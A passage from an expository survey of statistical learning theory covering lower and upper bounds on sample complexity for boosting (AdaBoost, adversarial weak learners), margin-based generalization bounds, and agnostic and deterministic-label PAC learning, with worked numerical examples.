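bits of uncertainty therefore remain.

Now suppose that the learner's error is below a small constant times d/(γ²n). Each rare point that the hypothesis gets wrong adds 1/(4n) to the error, so if the constant is small enough, the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than u/100 points. The target is then one of the labellings that differ from the hypothesis in at most u/100 places. There are fewer than 2^(0.09u) of these, so anyone who had the hypothesis and knew that it was accurate would have at most 0.09u bits of uncertainty left. But the learner computed the hypothesis from the sample, so the hypothesis can't contain information about the target that the sample lacks. (By Yao's principle, the learner may be assumed deterministic.)

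Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is this accurate. Whether it is accurate is worth at most one bit, and when it is not, the uncertainty is at most u bits. So

u/2 ≤ 1 + 0.09u × p + u × (1 − p),

which gives p ≤ 2/3 for u ≥ 10. With probability at least 1/3, the error is at least of order d/(γ²n), and some fixed target in C is at least as bad as the average. Setting the error equal to ε gives the lower bound d/(εγ²). The other term, (1/ε) log(1/δ), comes from the ordinary PAC lower bound.

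With u = 1,000, the target starts with at least 999 bits of uncertainty, and a typical sample reveals about 250 of them or fewer. About 750 remain, far more than the roughly 78 bits needed to specify a labelling within 10 changes of a given hypothesis. The proof therefore has slack. The sample contains at most about u/4 different points on average, and using that figure instead of u/2 raises the lower bound on the failure probability above 0.7 for large u.

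The learner may know H, C and the distribution, and it needn't use a weak learner. The bound therefore covers every way of exploiting the fact that the target is weakly learnable.

Entropy is convenient here, but the argument also works with fair coin tosses. By a counting lemma of Sauer and Shelah, any class that contains at least half of the labellings of u points shatters at least (u − 1)/2 of the points. So the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues applies directly to C and gives a bound of the same order. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) avoids the missing labellings altogether. The proof there uses enough random rules that H fails for any given labelling with probability at most 2^(−u−1). The probability that H fails for at least one of the 2ᵘ labellings is then at most 1/2, so some H works for all of them, and each unseen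 label is again a fair coin toss. The lower failure probability increases the size of H only by a factor of about u, which hardly affects the VC dimension.

### A weak learner that errs on purpose

Larsen and Ritzert match their lower bound with a learner that runs a version of AdaBoost on each of the overlapping training sets from Hanneke's learner, then takes a vote among the resulting classifiers, which are themselves votes. The key step in the proof is that a vote with margins of at least γ/2 on order d/γ² + log(1/δ) examples has error at most 1/200. They use this in place of the classical guarantee in Hanneke's argument about overlapping mistakes. Each level of the recursion multiplies the error bound by at most 144, which the factor of 1/200 more than offsets.

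AdaBoost is much simpler, but *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) proved that it can need more examples by a logarithmic factor. Like the proofs about careless consistent learners, this one concerns particular algorithms, so it can use a fixed target. The target labels every point 1, and all points are equally likely. The domain has on the order of n/ln(γ²n/d) points, so by a coupon-collector argument a sample of n examples misses at least order d/γ² of them with constant probability.

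For example, let d = 10 and γ = 0.1, so that d/γ² = 1,000, and let the domain have 1.5n/ln(γ²n/d) points. With n = 100,000, the domain has about 32,600 points, and about 1,500 of them are not in the sample. If the final vote is wrong on 1,000 of these, its error is 3.1%, which is 3.1 times d/(γ²n) = 1%. With n = 10 million and the vote again wrong on 1,000 points, the error is 6.1 times d/(γ²n).

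The weak learner can cause these errors because AdaBoost's weights never reach zero, so the learner receives every training example in every round. Given the domain, it can identify exactly which points are missing from the sample. It fixes a set F of about d/γ² of these points for all rounds. In each round it returns a rule that has advantage γ on the weighted sample but is wrong on slightly more than half of F, with an excess proportional to γ.

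A large random H contains such rules. When the weights are concentrated on order d/γ² points, a random rule has the required advantage with probability exponentially small in d, and it makes enough errors on F with a similar probability. These events are independent because they concern different points, so a set of rules exponentially large in d probably contains one that meets both requirements.

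Each rule does only slightly worse than a coin toss on F, but these small biases add up in the vote. At any point of F, the rules' answers are independent, and each is slightly more likely to be −1 than +1. AdaBoost chooses the voting weights using only the rules' performance on the sample, so the weights carry no information about F. At each point of F, the weighted sum of the answers is therefore negative by a small multiple of γ with probability at least 1/4.

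When the weights are spread over far more than d/γ² points, as in the first round, no random rule is likely to have advantage γ. The all-ones rule would have that advantage, but it is the target, and AdaBoost could give it enough weight to outvote the errors on F. Høgsgaard and colleagues instead add a rule h₀ that answers −1 on a block of order d/γ² points and 1 everywhere else. When the weights are spread out, h₀ is right on nearly all of the weight, so the weak learner can return it.

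However much weight AdaBoost gives h₀, the vote makes on the order of d/γ² mistakes. If the weight is below a certain multiple of γ, it can't offset the lean towards −1 on F. If the weight is larger, the mistakes occur on the block, where h₀ answers −1. To compensate, the random rules would have to lean towards 1 on the whole block by more than that multiple of γ. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that every weighted combination of the random rules falls short of this on at least a tenth of the block. In either case the error is at least of order

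(d/γ²) ÷ (n/ln(γ²n/d)) = d ln(γ²n/d)/(γ²n).

The weak learner must also have advantage γ on distributions that AdaBoost never produces. For these it uses a second, independent set of random rules, which provides the advantage with probability at least 3/4. The sample misses enough points outside the block with probability at least 1/4, and the attack then succeeds with probability at least 1/12. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 1/64, averaged over random hypothesis sets and samples. So there is a fixed H, chosen before the sample, for which the weak learner always has its advantage and AdaBoost has this large an error with probability at least 1/64.

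The proof uses only three properties of AdaBoost: it outputs a weighted vote whose weights depend on the sample alone, it gives every training example positive weight in every call to the weak learner, and it passes the weak learner the true labels. Several variants designed to enlarge the smallest margin, such as AdaBoost*ᵥ and DualLPBoost, share these properties, so the proof applies to them too.

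The attack fails if the weak learner receives only part of the sample. In the example with 32,600 points and 100,000 draws, suppose that each call passes on a random half of the draws. About 7,000 points are then absent from the call, but only about 1,500 of them are absent from the whole sample, and the weak learner can't distinguish these from the rest. If it picks 1,000 of the 7,000 to err on, nearly 800 of these are training points. They have positive weight in other calls, so a boosting algorithm can correct the errors. The weak learner can't err on all 7,000 either, because the rules in H can lean toward the wrong label by order γ on only about d/γ² points at once. Larsen and Ritzert's learner benefits from this effect because it runs AdaBoost on many different parts of the data.

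### AdaBoost's bound beside the optimal one

The classical guarantee for AdaBoost has two logarithmic factors. AdaBoost fits the sample with about ln(n)/γ² rules, and the classical bound for a class of votes of that size adds a logarithm of its own. In 2025 Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the second factor to the square of ln ln(γ²n/d), which grows extremely slowly. Høgsgaard removed this remainder in July 2026 and showed that AdaBoost's error is at most of order

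d ln(γ²n/d)/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n,

which matches the lower bound of 2023. (The lower bound assumes that γ is small, that d is at least of order ln(1/γ), and that n lies between order d/γ² and a number doubly exponential in d.)

The table gives the number of examples for constant δ, illustrated for d = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Learner | Order of the number of examples | Illustration |
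|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, older guarantee | d ln(1/(εγ)) ln(d/(εγ)) / (εγ²) | 6.4 million |
| AdaBoost, upper and lower bound | d ln(1/ε) / (εγ²) | 460,000 |
| Vote among AdaBoost classifiers | d/(εγ²) | 100,000 |

Høgsgaard's proof uses a hypothetical second sample of m points, with m about εn/2. If a vote has margin γ on all n training examples but has error at least ε, then it is wrong on all m new points with probability at least εᵐ. By symmetry, any m of the n + m points are equally likely to be the new ones. The sets of points on which some vote can be wrong, while having margin γ on all the others, form a family with VC dimension of order d/γ². This family has few members compared with the number of ways to choose m of the n + m points, so the new points rarely form one of its sets. The only logarithm in the argument comes from counting the family's members. Høgsgaard acknowledges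 that the idea for this proof came out of exchanges with the language model ChatGPT 5.5.

### Lower bounds in terms of margins

Researchers first studied margins to explain an odd observation about AdaBoost. Its accuracy on new data often kept improving after it had already classified every training example correctly, although each round made the classifier more complicated. In 1998 Schapire and others found that the margins were still growing during these rounds. They proved that, for every vote over a finite H and every margin θ, the error is at most

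τ + order √(ln|H| ln n/(θ²n)),

where τ is the fraction of training examples with margin below θ. Leo Breiman improved this in 1999 for votes with τ = 0, to order ln|H| ln n/(θ²n). A bound that Gao and Zhou proved in 2013 covers both cases.

For two decades nobody knew how close these bounds were to the truth. Grønlund and colleagues proved the first lower bounds in 2019. One of them applies to every learning algorithm. For a suitable H and for some distribution, there is a vote with margin θ on all but a fraction τ of the sample, yet the algorithm's own error is, with probability at least 1/100, at least

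τ + order (ln|H|/(θ²n) + √(τ ln|H|/(θ²n))).

For τ = 0, the proof uses an anchor point and about ln|H|/θ² rare points with random labels. The terms with τ come from additional points whose labels are partly random. H doesn't handle every labelling here either, but Grønlund and colleagues get around this without entropy. For all but a tiny fraction of the labellings, some vote over H has margin θ, and the algorithm does badly on a constant fraction, so some labelling has both properties.

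Their other lower bound contains the missing factor of ln n in the first term, but it shows only that a bad vote exists. The domain has about n/ln n points, all with label 1, so a coupon-collector argument again leaves many unseen. One can choose ln|H|/θ² unseen points and find a vote that is wrong on all of them but still has margin θ on the whole sample. This works because the size that H needs depends on the number of points the vote labels −1 and hardly at all on the size of the domain. The result rules out a better bound for every vote with large margins, but some algorithms might never output the bad vote. The 2023 attack can make AdaBoost output a vote of this kind.

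One gap remained in the term under the square root, where Gao and Zhou's bound has a factor ln n. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, proved a lower bound with the factor ln(1/τ) there and conjectured that it was the right one. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, confirmed this in November 2025. If we leave out the terms for δ, they showed that the error of every vote over a finite H is at most

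τ + order (√(τ ln(e/τ) ln|H|/(θ²n)) + ln(θ²n/ln|H|) ln|H|/(θ²n)).

The 1998 proof compares a vote with the average of a few rules drawn at random from it, where each rule's share of the vote is its probability of being drawn. It draws about ln(n)/θ² rules so that the two agree on nearly every point, and this introduces the factor ln n. Larsen and Schalburg need fewer rules because they keep two negative terms that the older proof dropped, which partly cancel the approximation error. The gain is modest. For n = 100,000 and τ = 0.1, the logarithmic factor under the root falls from 11.5 to 3.3, which shrinks the whole square-root term by a factor of about 1.9 if the constants are equal. But the upper and lower bounds now agree for finite H except when n is extremely large.

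For infinite sets of VC dimension d, Høgsgaard's bound settles the case in which every training example has a large margin. The best form of the bound is still unknown when some examples have small margins, and Larsen and Schalburg could not extend their method to that case.

### Weak learners that people actually use

The weak learner in the AdaBoost lower bound has access to the whole domain, finds the points missing from the sample, and is designed to err on them. Weak learners used in practice usually look for a rule with low weighted error and don't choose which missing points to get wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that AdaBoost will use more data than necessary on a typical problem. It shows that any better guarantee for AdaBoost must use some fact about the weak learner besides γ and d.

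The objection applies less directly to the lower bound for all learners, because in its proof only the target is hidden and there is no malicious weak learner. But that proof also relies on a specially designed H, and da Cunha and colleagues show that common hypothesis sets behave quite differently. They study the γ-VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points on which H can weakly learn every labelling. (Their γ is twice the advantage, which affects only constants.) Every learner needs at least on the order of the γ-VC dimension divided by ε examples, because every labelling of those points is a possible target. For any H, the γ-VC dimension is at most of order d/γ², and the random hypothesis sets reach this order.

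Decision stumps, a classic choice of weak rule, fall far short of d/γ². A stump compares one feature with a threshold. If an even number k of points are labelled alternately 1 and −1 in order along a single feature, any stump is right on at most k/2 + 1 of them, so its advantage on equal weights is at most 1/k. Stumps on one feature can therefore weakly learn every labelling of a set with advantage 0.01 only if the set has at most 100 points. Their VC dimension is 2, so d/γ² would suggest 20,000.

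For stumps on v features, where v is at most 1/γ², da Cunha and colleagues find that the γ-VC dimension grows like √v/γ, up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension grows only like log v, so adding features increases what boosting can express much faster than one would expect from the VC dimension. But the growth in 1/γ is much slower than in the worst case. For boxes in a fixed number of dimensions, which are the regions described by the leaves of a decision tree, the γ-VC dimension also grows like 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

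A learner can benefit from this structure without knowing it. Da Cunha and colleagues analyse bagging with AdaBoost trained on each resample. The sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the γ-VC dimension evaluated at a constant fraction of γ. Resampling therefore removes the logarithmic factor, and the guarantee automatically improves when the weak rules are simple.

Experiments also show that margins alone don't determine how well boosting works. Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting method, on a standard forest cover data set, using decision trees of the same size for both. AdaBoost had much larger margins, so the margin bounds favoured it, but LightGBM had a slightly lower test error.

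This happens because AdaBoost's trees always output 1 or −1, while LightGBM's output numbers in between, and only about 1 in 5,000 of these exceeded 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose the first tree labels a point correctly with full confidence and all later trees output 0 there. The prediction never changes, but after t equally weighted trees the margin has shrunk to 1/t. Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for the size of the outputs, and in favourable cases it replaces 1/θ² with 1/θ. They point out that every rule in the earlier lower-bound constructions outputs 1 or −1, so those bounds don't carry over to trees whose outputs are mostly tiny.

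A milder version of the attack could still happen by accident. AdaBoost presents the same set of points in every round, so a weak learner that treats absent points in a fixed way does so every time, and the votes reinforce the result. A decision tree might send every unknown category down the same default branch. If these labels are wrong, reweighting never corrects them, because no training example reveals the mistake. Training on different random parts of the data exposes some of these errors, since a category absent from one part often appears in another.

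## Noisy or mismatched labels: when seeing a point is not enough

In nearly all the proofs so far, one example was enough to reveal a point's label, so a learner could go wrong only on points missing from its sample. When labels are noisy, a learner can see every point many times and still not know each point's best label. This is why the agnostic setting, where there may be no concept that fits all the labels, can require on the order of d/ε² examples instead of d/ε.

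### Coins with a hidden bias

Let each example be drawn uniformly from d points that the class C shatters. Each point has a hidden sign, plus or minus, chosen by a fair coin toss. Every time a point appears, its label is drawn independently and is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ if the sign is plus, and 1/2 − γ if the sign is minus.

The best concept labels each point according to its sign and has error 1/2 − γ. If a learner has the wrong sign for a point, its prediction there is wrong with probability 1/2 + γ instead of 1/2 − γ, which adds 2γ/d to its error. Its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the best concept's, is therefore 2γ times the fraction of signs it has wrong.

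The natural way to guess a sign is to take the majority of the labels seen at that point. Among m labels, the ones that agree with the sign outnumber the others by 2γm on average, but chance shifts this difference by about √m. So the majority becomes reliable only when m is of order 1/γ². No other method does much better. By an inequality due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, every method gets the sign wrong with probability at least

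1/2 − γ√m.

Suppose a drug helps 54% of patients with some illnesses and 46% of patients with others, so γ = 0.04. If a clinic treats one patient with an illness and uses the result to guess which group the illness belongs to, it is right 54% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs about 257 patients with that illness. One patient was enough in the earlier example, where the drug either always or never worked for an illness.

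A sample of n examples shows each point n/d times on average. The square root is concave, so the average of √m is at most √(n/d), and the learner's average excess error is at least

2γ × (1/2 − γ√(n/d)).

Now let γ = 4ε and n ≤ d/(256ε²). Then γ√(n/d) is at most 1/4, so the average excess error is at least 2ε. It can never be more than 2γ = 8ε. The 1989 proof for the realizable case arrived at the same two numbers, and the rest of the argument is the same. Some fixed choice of signs has average excess error of at least 2ε, and with those signs the excess error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. So for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ < 1/7, no learner meets the agnostic PAC requirement with

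d/(256ε²)

examples. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01 this is about 3,945 examples, compared with 312 in the realizable case. In the realizable proof, the factor 1/ε came from waiting for rare points. Here no point is rare, and 3,945 examples show each one about 39 times. The learner needs more because each of the d points takes order 1/γ² sightings, and γ is proportional to ε.

The constant 256 is loose. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016) found the exact form of the bound for the expected excess error. When n is much larger than d, it is

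0.16997 × √(d/n).

If a learner sees each point m times, the hardest label bias is about 0.38/√m, at which the majority of the observed labels is wrong 23% of the time. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the learner therefore needs about 29,200 examples, compared with a bound of about 1,840 in the realizable case.

Requiring the learner to succeed with probability 1 − δ adds a second term to the lower bound. Zhang's lecture notes *CSC 665* (2019) give the complete bound as order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². A learner that outputs the concept with the fewest training errors needs at most a constant factor more examples than this.

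### Measuring what a sample reveals

Statisticians have three standard methods for such proofs, named after Le Cam, Patrice Assouad and Robert Fano. Each reduces estimation to testing, then uses information theory to bound how often any test must fail (*Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization*, 2019).

Le Cam's method compares two candidate distributions for the data. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose a fair coin picks one of the candidates and a test must say which. The event "the test names the first candidate" has nearly the same probability under both if the distance is small, so the test is wrong with probability at least

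(1 − distance)/2.

In the version in *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024), multiplying this factor by the loss of an estimate halfway between the two candidates gives a lower bound on the loss itself.

For the coins, the candidates are m tosses with bias γ towards 1 and m tosses with the same bias towards 0. To bound the distance, multiply the two probabilities of each outcome, take the square root and add up the results. For one toss the sum is √(1 − 4γ²), and for m independent tosses it is the m-th power of this. The distance is at most the square root of one minus the square of that sum:

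√(1 − (1 − 4γ²)ᵐ) ≤ 2γ√m.

Substituting this into Le Cam's bound gives the probability 1/2 − γ√m used above.

Comparing two candidates is enough to prove the ln(1/δ) term. Devroye and Lugosi compare one choice of signs with the choice that reverses every sign. Every hypothesis is wrong on at least half of the points under one of the two, so a learner that confuses them fails. But this comparison does not show how the number of examples needed grows with d.

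Assouad's method supplies the factor d. According to *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024), he extended Le Cam's test from two candidates to many about a decade later. The candidates are now the 2ᵈ choices of signs, which correspond to the corners of a d-dimensional cube. For each of the d points, the method applies Le Cam's bound to pairs of corners that differ only in that point's sign, then adds up the d results. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes this as turning one estimation problem into many yes-or-no tests. The calculation above was an example of this method, which works because the excess error is a sum over points.

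Fano's method counts bits. Choose M candidates that are far enough apart that a learner with small error must have identified the right one, which takes log₂ M bits of information. If the sample contains only I bits about the candidate, Fano's inequality says that the learner is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

For d ≥ 8, there is a set of at least 2^(d/8) sign patterns in which any two differ on at least an eighth of the points. Identifying one pattern in this set takes at least d/8 bits. A noiseless label can provide a whole bit about the hidden sign, but a label from a coin of bias γ provides at most 4γ² bits, which is 0.0064 bits for γ = 0.04. The learner therefore needs on the order of d/γ² examples, the same order as before.

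The entropy argument about boosting had the same structure. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, generalized it to examples that are independent given the target. The number of examples needed is at least the information about the target that the learner's hypothesis must contain, divided by the information about the target in one example. This bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution and the noise process.

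Their formula shows that noise can bring back a logarithmic factor in the number of examples needed. In their main application, noise flips each label with a fixed probability and the learner must still come within ε of the target. For half-spaces, boxes and some other classes, this takes order (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, while order d/ε is enough without noise.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 machines is faulty, each makes 0.1% of the output, and the inspector's error must be below 0.1%. The inspector then has to find the faulty machine, which takes about 10 bits of information. Without noise, each test gives 0.0114 bits on average, so the inspector needs to test at least about 870 products. If 10% of the test results are wrong, each test gives only 0.0025 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 3,900. With accurate tests, a single defect identifies the machine, but with noisy tests most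 reported defects are false alarms. As the number N of machines grows, the minimum grows like N without noise and like N log N with noise.

The factor 1/ε² appears only when the label bias can be as small as ε. At a fixed noise rate, a constant number of extra sightings of each point is enough to overcome the noise.

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives all three methods from one theorem, which also covers learners that choose what to observe. The paper notes that a version of Le Cam's method that compares mixtures of distributions includes the two-point method and Assouad's. The classical form of Fano's method does not fit this version, because it measures difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of logarithms of probability ratios, instead of total variation.

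### When the best concept makes few mistakes

The labels in the hard distribution above are so noisy that even the best concept is wrong almost half the time. Let τ be the error of the best concept. If τ is small, the learner needs fewer examples, and we can use the anchor point from the basic proof to find how many.

Give d − 1 rare points a total probability of q, with biased coins for labels, and let the anchor always have the label 1. The best concept's error is τ = q(1/2 − γ), so q is at least 2τ. Each rare point appears nq/(d − 1) times on average, and the same calculation gives an average excess error of at least

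2γq × (1/2 − γ√(nq/(d − 1))).

With γ = ¼√((d − 1)/(nq)) this equals ⅛√(q(d − 1)/n), which is at least

⅛ × √(2τ(d − 1)/n).

The sample has to be large enough to make γ at most 1/2. Only a fraction q of the examples carry information about the signs, so the learner needs on the order of τd/ε² examples. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, this is 252,500 examples at τ = 25%, 50,500 at τ = 5% and 10,100 at τ = 1%. The last figure equals d/ε, so once τ falls to about ε, the noise no longer increases the order of the bound.

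Devroye and Lugosi proved a bound of this form in 1995, with a constant of about 1/705,000 in the sample size. Their confidence term is much tighter. For ε ≤ τ ≤ 1/4, every learner needs at least

(τ/(4ε²)) × ln(1/(4δ))

examples.

Putting such results together, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, state the lower bound on excess error for every learner and every level of τ. With probability at least δ it is at least of order

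√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

For years nobody knew whether any learner achieved this bound. Choosing the concept with the fewest training errors misses it by a factor of √ln(1/τ) in the square-root term and by a logarithmic factor in the last term. Every proper learner has the same gap in the square-root term.

The improper learner that Hanneke and colleagues introduced in 2024 removes the loss in the square-root term by exploiting disagreement. Suppose two concepts both have error close to τ but disagree on a noticeable share of points. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so their error on the points where they agree must be less than τ. The algorithm repeatedly finds such pairs until either the remaining good concepts barely differ or the best error on the points where the two concepts in every pair agree is much smaller than τ. It then trains one concept for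 those points and another for the rest, which have total probability at most 8τ. Splitting the data between rounds multiplies the last term by log⁵(n/d).

In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues removed that factor with a learner that matches the lower bound at every τ. It starts from the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which predicts a point's label by following a link between two labellings that differ only there. If each sample point in turn has its label hidden, the algorithm's mistakes are the links that point away from the true labelling. In the agnostic case the graph has to include all labellings, since the true one may not belong to any concept. If the best concept disagrees with the true labelling at ρ sample points, Mathiasen and colleagues direct the links so that fewer than

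ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7202d

point away from it. The coefficient of ρ is exactly 1, so the learner can compete with the best concept itself. An earlier construction by Philip Long had a larger coefficient and could only guarantee a multiple of τ.

To direct the links, we find the concept that best fits the labels on a random half of the sample points, chosen to exclude the hidden one. The two labellings that a link joins differ only at the hidden point, so they lead to the same concept, whose prediction there matches exactly one of them. Averaging over all such halves gives each link a fraction in each direction, and a matching theorem by Philip Hall turns the fractions into whole directions. The learner then averages predictors trained on longer and longer parts of the sample, which makes large errors unlikely, and uses fresh data to choose the cutoff above which the average counts as a 1. A plain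 majority vote could double the error, which is harmless when τ = 0 but would spoil the comparison with a best concept that makes mistakes.

The constant in the proof is 7 × 10⁸. With d = 101, no noise and ε = δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires more than seven trillion examples, so the theorem establishes only the order of growth of the sample size.

### Labels fixed by a rule outside the class

Labels can disagree with every concept in the class even when there is no noise. For example, a detailed medical scan may completely determine whether a patient has a tumour, although no concept in the class captures the rule. Ben-David and Urner (2014) studied this case in *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels*. A fixed function labels every point but need not belong to the class. The learner still competes with the best concept in the class, which may make many mistakes.

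When the label of a point never changes, one look at each of the d points reveals every label, so the coin argument fails on those points alone. It still works if the class is rich enough. We replace each point with a block of very many points on which every concept is constant, and we set each point's label with one toss of the block's biased coin. A sample of moderate size almost never contains the same point twice, so every draw looks like a fresh toss to the learner. If the class contains all 2ᵈ ways to label d such blocks, however large the blocks are, the learner again needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

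The number of examples needed therefore depends on how many points two concepts can disagree on. The diameter K of a class is the largest number of points on which two of its concepts differ. Thresholds on a line have infinite diameter, because two thresholds differ on the whole interval between them. If a class contains every concept that labels at most five points 1, then K = 10. Ben-David and Urner showed that every class with infinite diameter needs at least order log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

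With a finite diameter, a learner can simply memorise. Fix any concept h₀, give every point in the sample its known label, and follow h₀ elsewhere. Compared with the best concept, this learner makes extra mistakes only at unseen points where h₀ and the best concept differ. There are at most K of these, and each contributes at most 1/(en) to the expected error, as in the calculation for the careful inspector. The expected excess error is therefore at most

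K/(en),

and on the order of K/ε examples are enough, apart from logarithms.

A proper learner must output a rule from the class, so it cannot always memorise the labels it sees, and it may need many more examples as a result. Ben-David and Urner describe a class that an improper learner can learn from about d/ε examples, while every proper learner needs order d/ε². Two points are enough to show why. Suppose x has label 1 and y has label 0, and the class contains only the rule that labels both 1 and the rule that labels both 0. One of the points has probability 1/2 + γ and the other 1/2 − γ. After a few examples the learner knows both labels. But a proper learner must get one of the points wrong, so it should choose the less probable one, and finding out which that is takes on the order of 1/γ² examples.

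After Ben-David and Urner's paper, memorising gave an upper bound of about K/ε for classes of finite diameter, and the only known lower bound was the ordinary realizable one of order d/ε. Ben-David, Hanneke, Mansouri and Shaeiri closed most of this wide gap in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*.

### One toss for each of k rare points

The lower bound starts with two concepts that agree on an anchor point and disagree on k rare points. The rare points have total probability q, divided equally. A fair coin picks which concept to favour, and this choice is the hidden sign. Each rare point then receives the favoured concept's label with probability 1/2 + γ and the other concept's label with probability 1/2 − γ. Each rare point's label is drawn only once and then stays fixed.

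The favoured concept has error about q(1/2 − γ), and a learner that ignores the sign and guesses at random on the rare points has error about q/2. The difference is qγ, so the proof sets qγ to a constant multiple of ε. A learner can close this difference by memorising or by discovering the sign, so the proof has to prevent both.

Suppose the learner has seen M of the rare points, knows their labels and guesses the rest at random. Its error is about (q/2)(1 − M/k). This matches the favoured concept when M = 2γk, so the sample must contain fewer than order γk rare points. A sample of n examples has nq rare draws on average, which gives the condition nq ≲ γk, where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". Since q is of order ε/γ, this becomes

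n ≲ kγ²/ε.

The labels that the learner has seen also carry information about the sign. Each new rare point supplies an amount of order γ², and repeated draws supply none, so the sample contains at most order nqγ² = nεγ. Let B be the information budget, which is the amount of information about the hidden signs that a sample can contain while every learner still gets them wrong too often. For a single sign and failure probability δ, B is of order log(1/δ), because the chance that a test fails can shrink no faster than exponentially in the information. The requirement nεγ ≲ B gives

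n ≲ B/(εγ).

As γ grows, the first limit on n rises and the second falls. The proof can choose γ freely, and the best choice makes the two limits equal. Then kγ² = B/γ, so

γ ≈ (B/k)^(1/3) and n ≈ k^(1/3) B^(2/3)/ε.

The full proof turns any learner into a test for the sign. The test picks the concept that agrees with most of the learner's predictions on the unseen rare points. For samples below the stated size, the information bound shows that every test is wrong with probability at least 8δ. When this test is wrong, the learner's predictions match the wrong concept on at least half of the unseen points, so its excess error is at least (19/32)qγ, which is more than ε.

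This last step can fail if the sample contains unusually many rare points, the tosses do not clearly favour the intended concept, or the learner's guesses on unseen points are unusually lucky. Each of these events has probability at most δ, so the learner's excess error exceeds ε with probability at least 8δ − 3δ = 5δ.

That probability is an average over the hidden sign, the k tosses and the sample. Some combination of a sign and k labels must be at least as bad as the average, so the proof fixes that combination. Every point then has one definite label, as the setting requires, and only the sample is random. The agnostic proof fixes only the signs, so its labels stay noisy, whereas this proof uses random labels only to show that a hard labelling exists.

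To bring in the VC dimension, the proof divides the k rare points into d equal blocks and gives each block a hidden sign. The class contains the 2ᵈ concepts that are constant on every block, so its VC dimension is d and its diameter is k. Assouad's method shows that a learner with too little information gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average. The budget B is now of order d, and the bound is of order k^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε.

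### A thousand points of disagreement

If two diagnostic rules agree on all common cases and disagree on 1,000 rare ones, then K = 1,000. Ignoring constants and setting B = 1 gives γ = 0.1, so one rule is right on roughly 600 of the rare cases and the other on about 400. The bound is 10/ε, compared with 1,000/ε for memorising alone and 1/ε² for ordinary agnostic learning.

| ε | Memorising alone, K/ε | Ordinary agnostic bound, 1/ε² | Cube-root bound, K^(1/3)/ε |
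|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

At ε = 0.1 the last two columns agree because q = ε/γ has reached 1. For larger ε, the rare points would need a total probability above 1. The cube-root bound therefore holds only when ε is at most of order (B/K)^(1/3). Above that, the ordinary agnostic bound applies, as if the diameter were infinite.

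At ε = 0.01 the rare cases have total probability 0.1, so 1,000 examples contain about 100 of them. This reaches both limits at once, since 100 is γK and each case supplies about γ² = 0.01 of a budget of 1. The true constants matter, though. A learner that picks the rule most of those 100 cases support picks the worse one only about 3% of the time. With 100 examples, it sees about 10 rare cases and picks the worse rule about a quarter of the time, which gives it an excess error of about 1.9% in those cases.

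The matching upper bound comes from a learner that combines the two strategies. It finds the concept with the fewest training errors, then overrides it with the known label at every point in the sample. Suppose two concepts disagree on a region of probability q, and the sample has m draws from it. The learner is likely to pick the worse concept only if the better one is more accurate there by at most order 1/√m, so the mistake adds at most about q/√m to the error. Memorising reduces the error by about qm/K, which fully offsets the mistake once m reaches order K^(2/3), or 100 for K = 1,000. For smaller m, the added error is about √(q/n), since m is about nq in a sample of n examples. This is largest when q is K^(2/3)/n, where it equals K^(1/3)/n. For two concepts with K = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the proved guarantee requires about 36,000 examples.

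For constant δ and small ε, every class of diameter K and VC dimension d, apart from degenerate cases, needs at least order (K^(1/3) + d)/ε examples. Order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are always enough, up to logarithms. Classes made of blocks need that many, so their requirement grows with the cube root of K. The old lower and upper bounds were d/ε and K/ε. With K = 1,000 and d = 8, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound rises from 8/ε to 18/ε and the upper bound falls from 1,000/ε to 40/ε, which is what the block class requires.

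The cube root depends on the examples being random. In online learning, an opponent may choose the points, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. Memorising then guarantees at most K more mistakes than the best concept. For some classes, the opponent can force a constant fraction of K extra mistakes on long sequences, even though these classes are among the simplest to learn online when some concept fits all the labels. The opponent never repeats a point, so memorised labels don't help.

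Classes with infinite diameter can also be easier to learn than their VC dimension suggests. For example, rules that combine a threshold on a line with arbitrary labels on 50 separate points have VC dimension 51, but changing each rule on at most 50 points leaves only a threshold, whose VC dimension is 1. A learner can memorise the labels of the 50 points, so only the threshold needs 1/ε² examples. With constants and logarithms left out, ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 examples for the threshold and 5,000 for the points, far fewer than the 510,000 given by d/ε².

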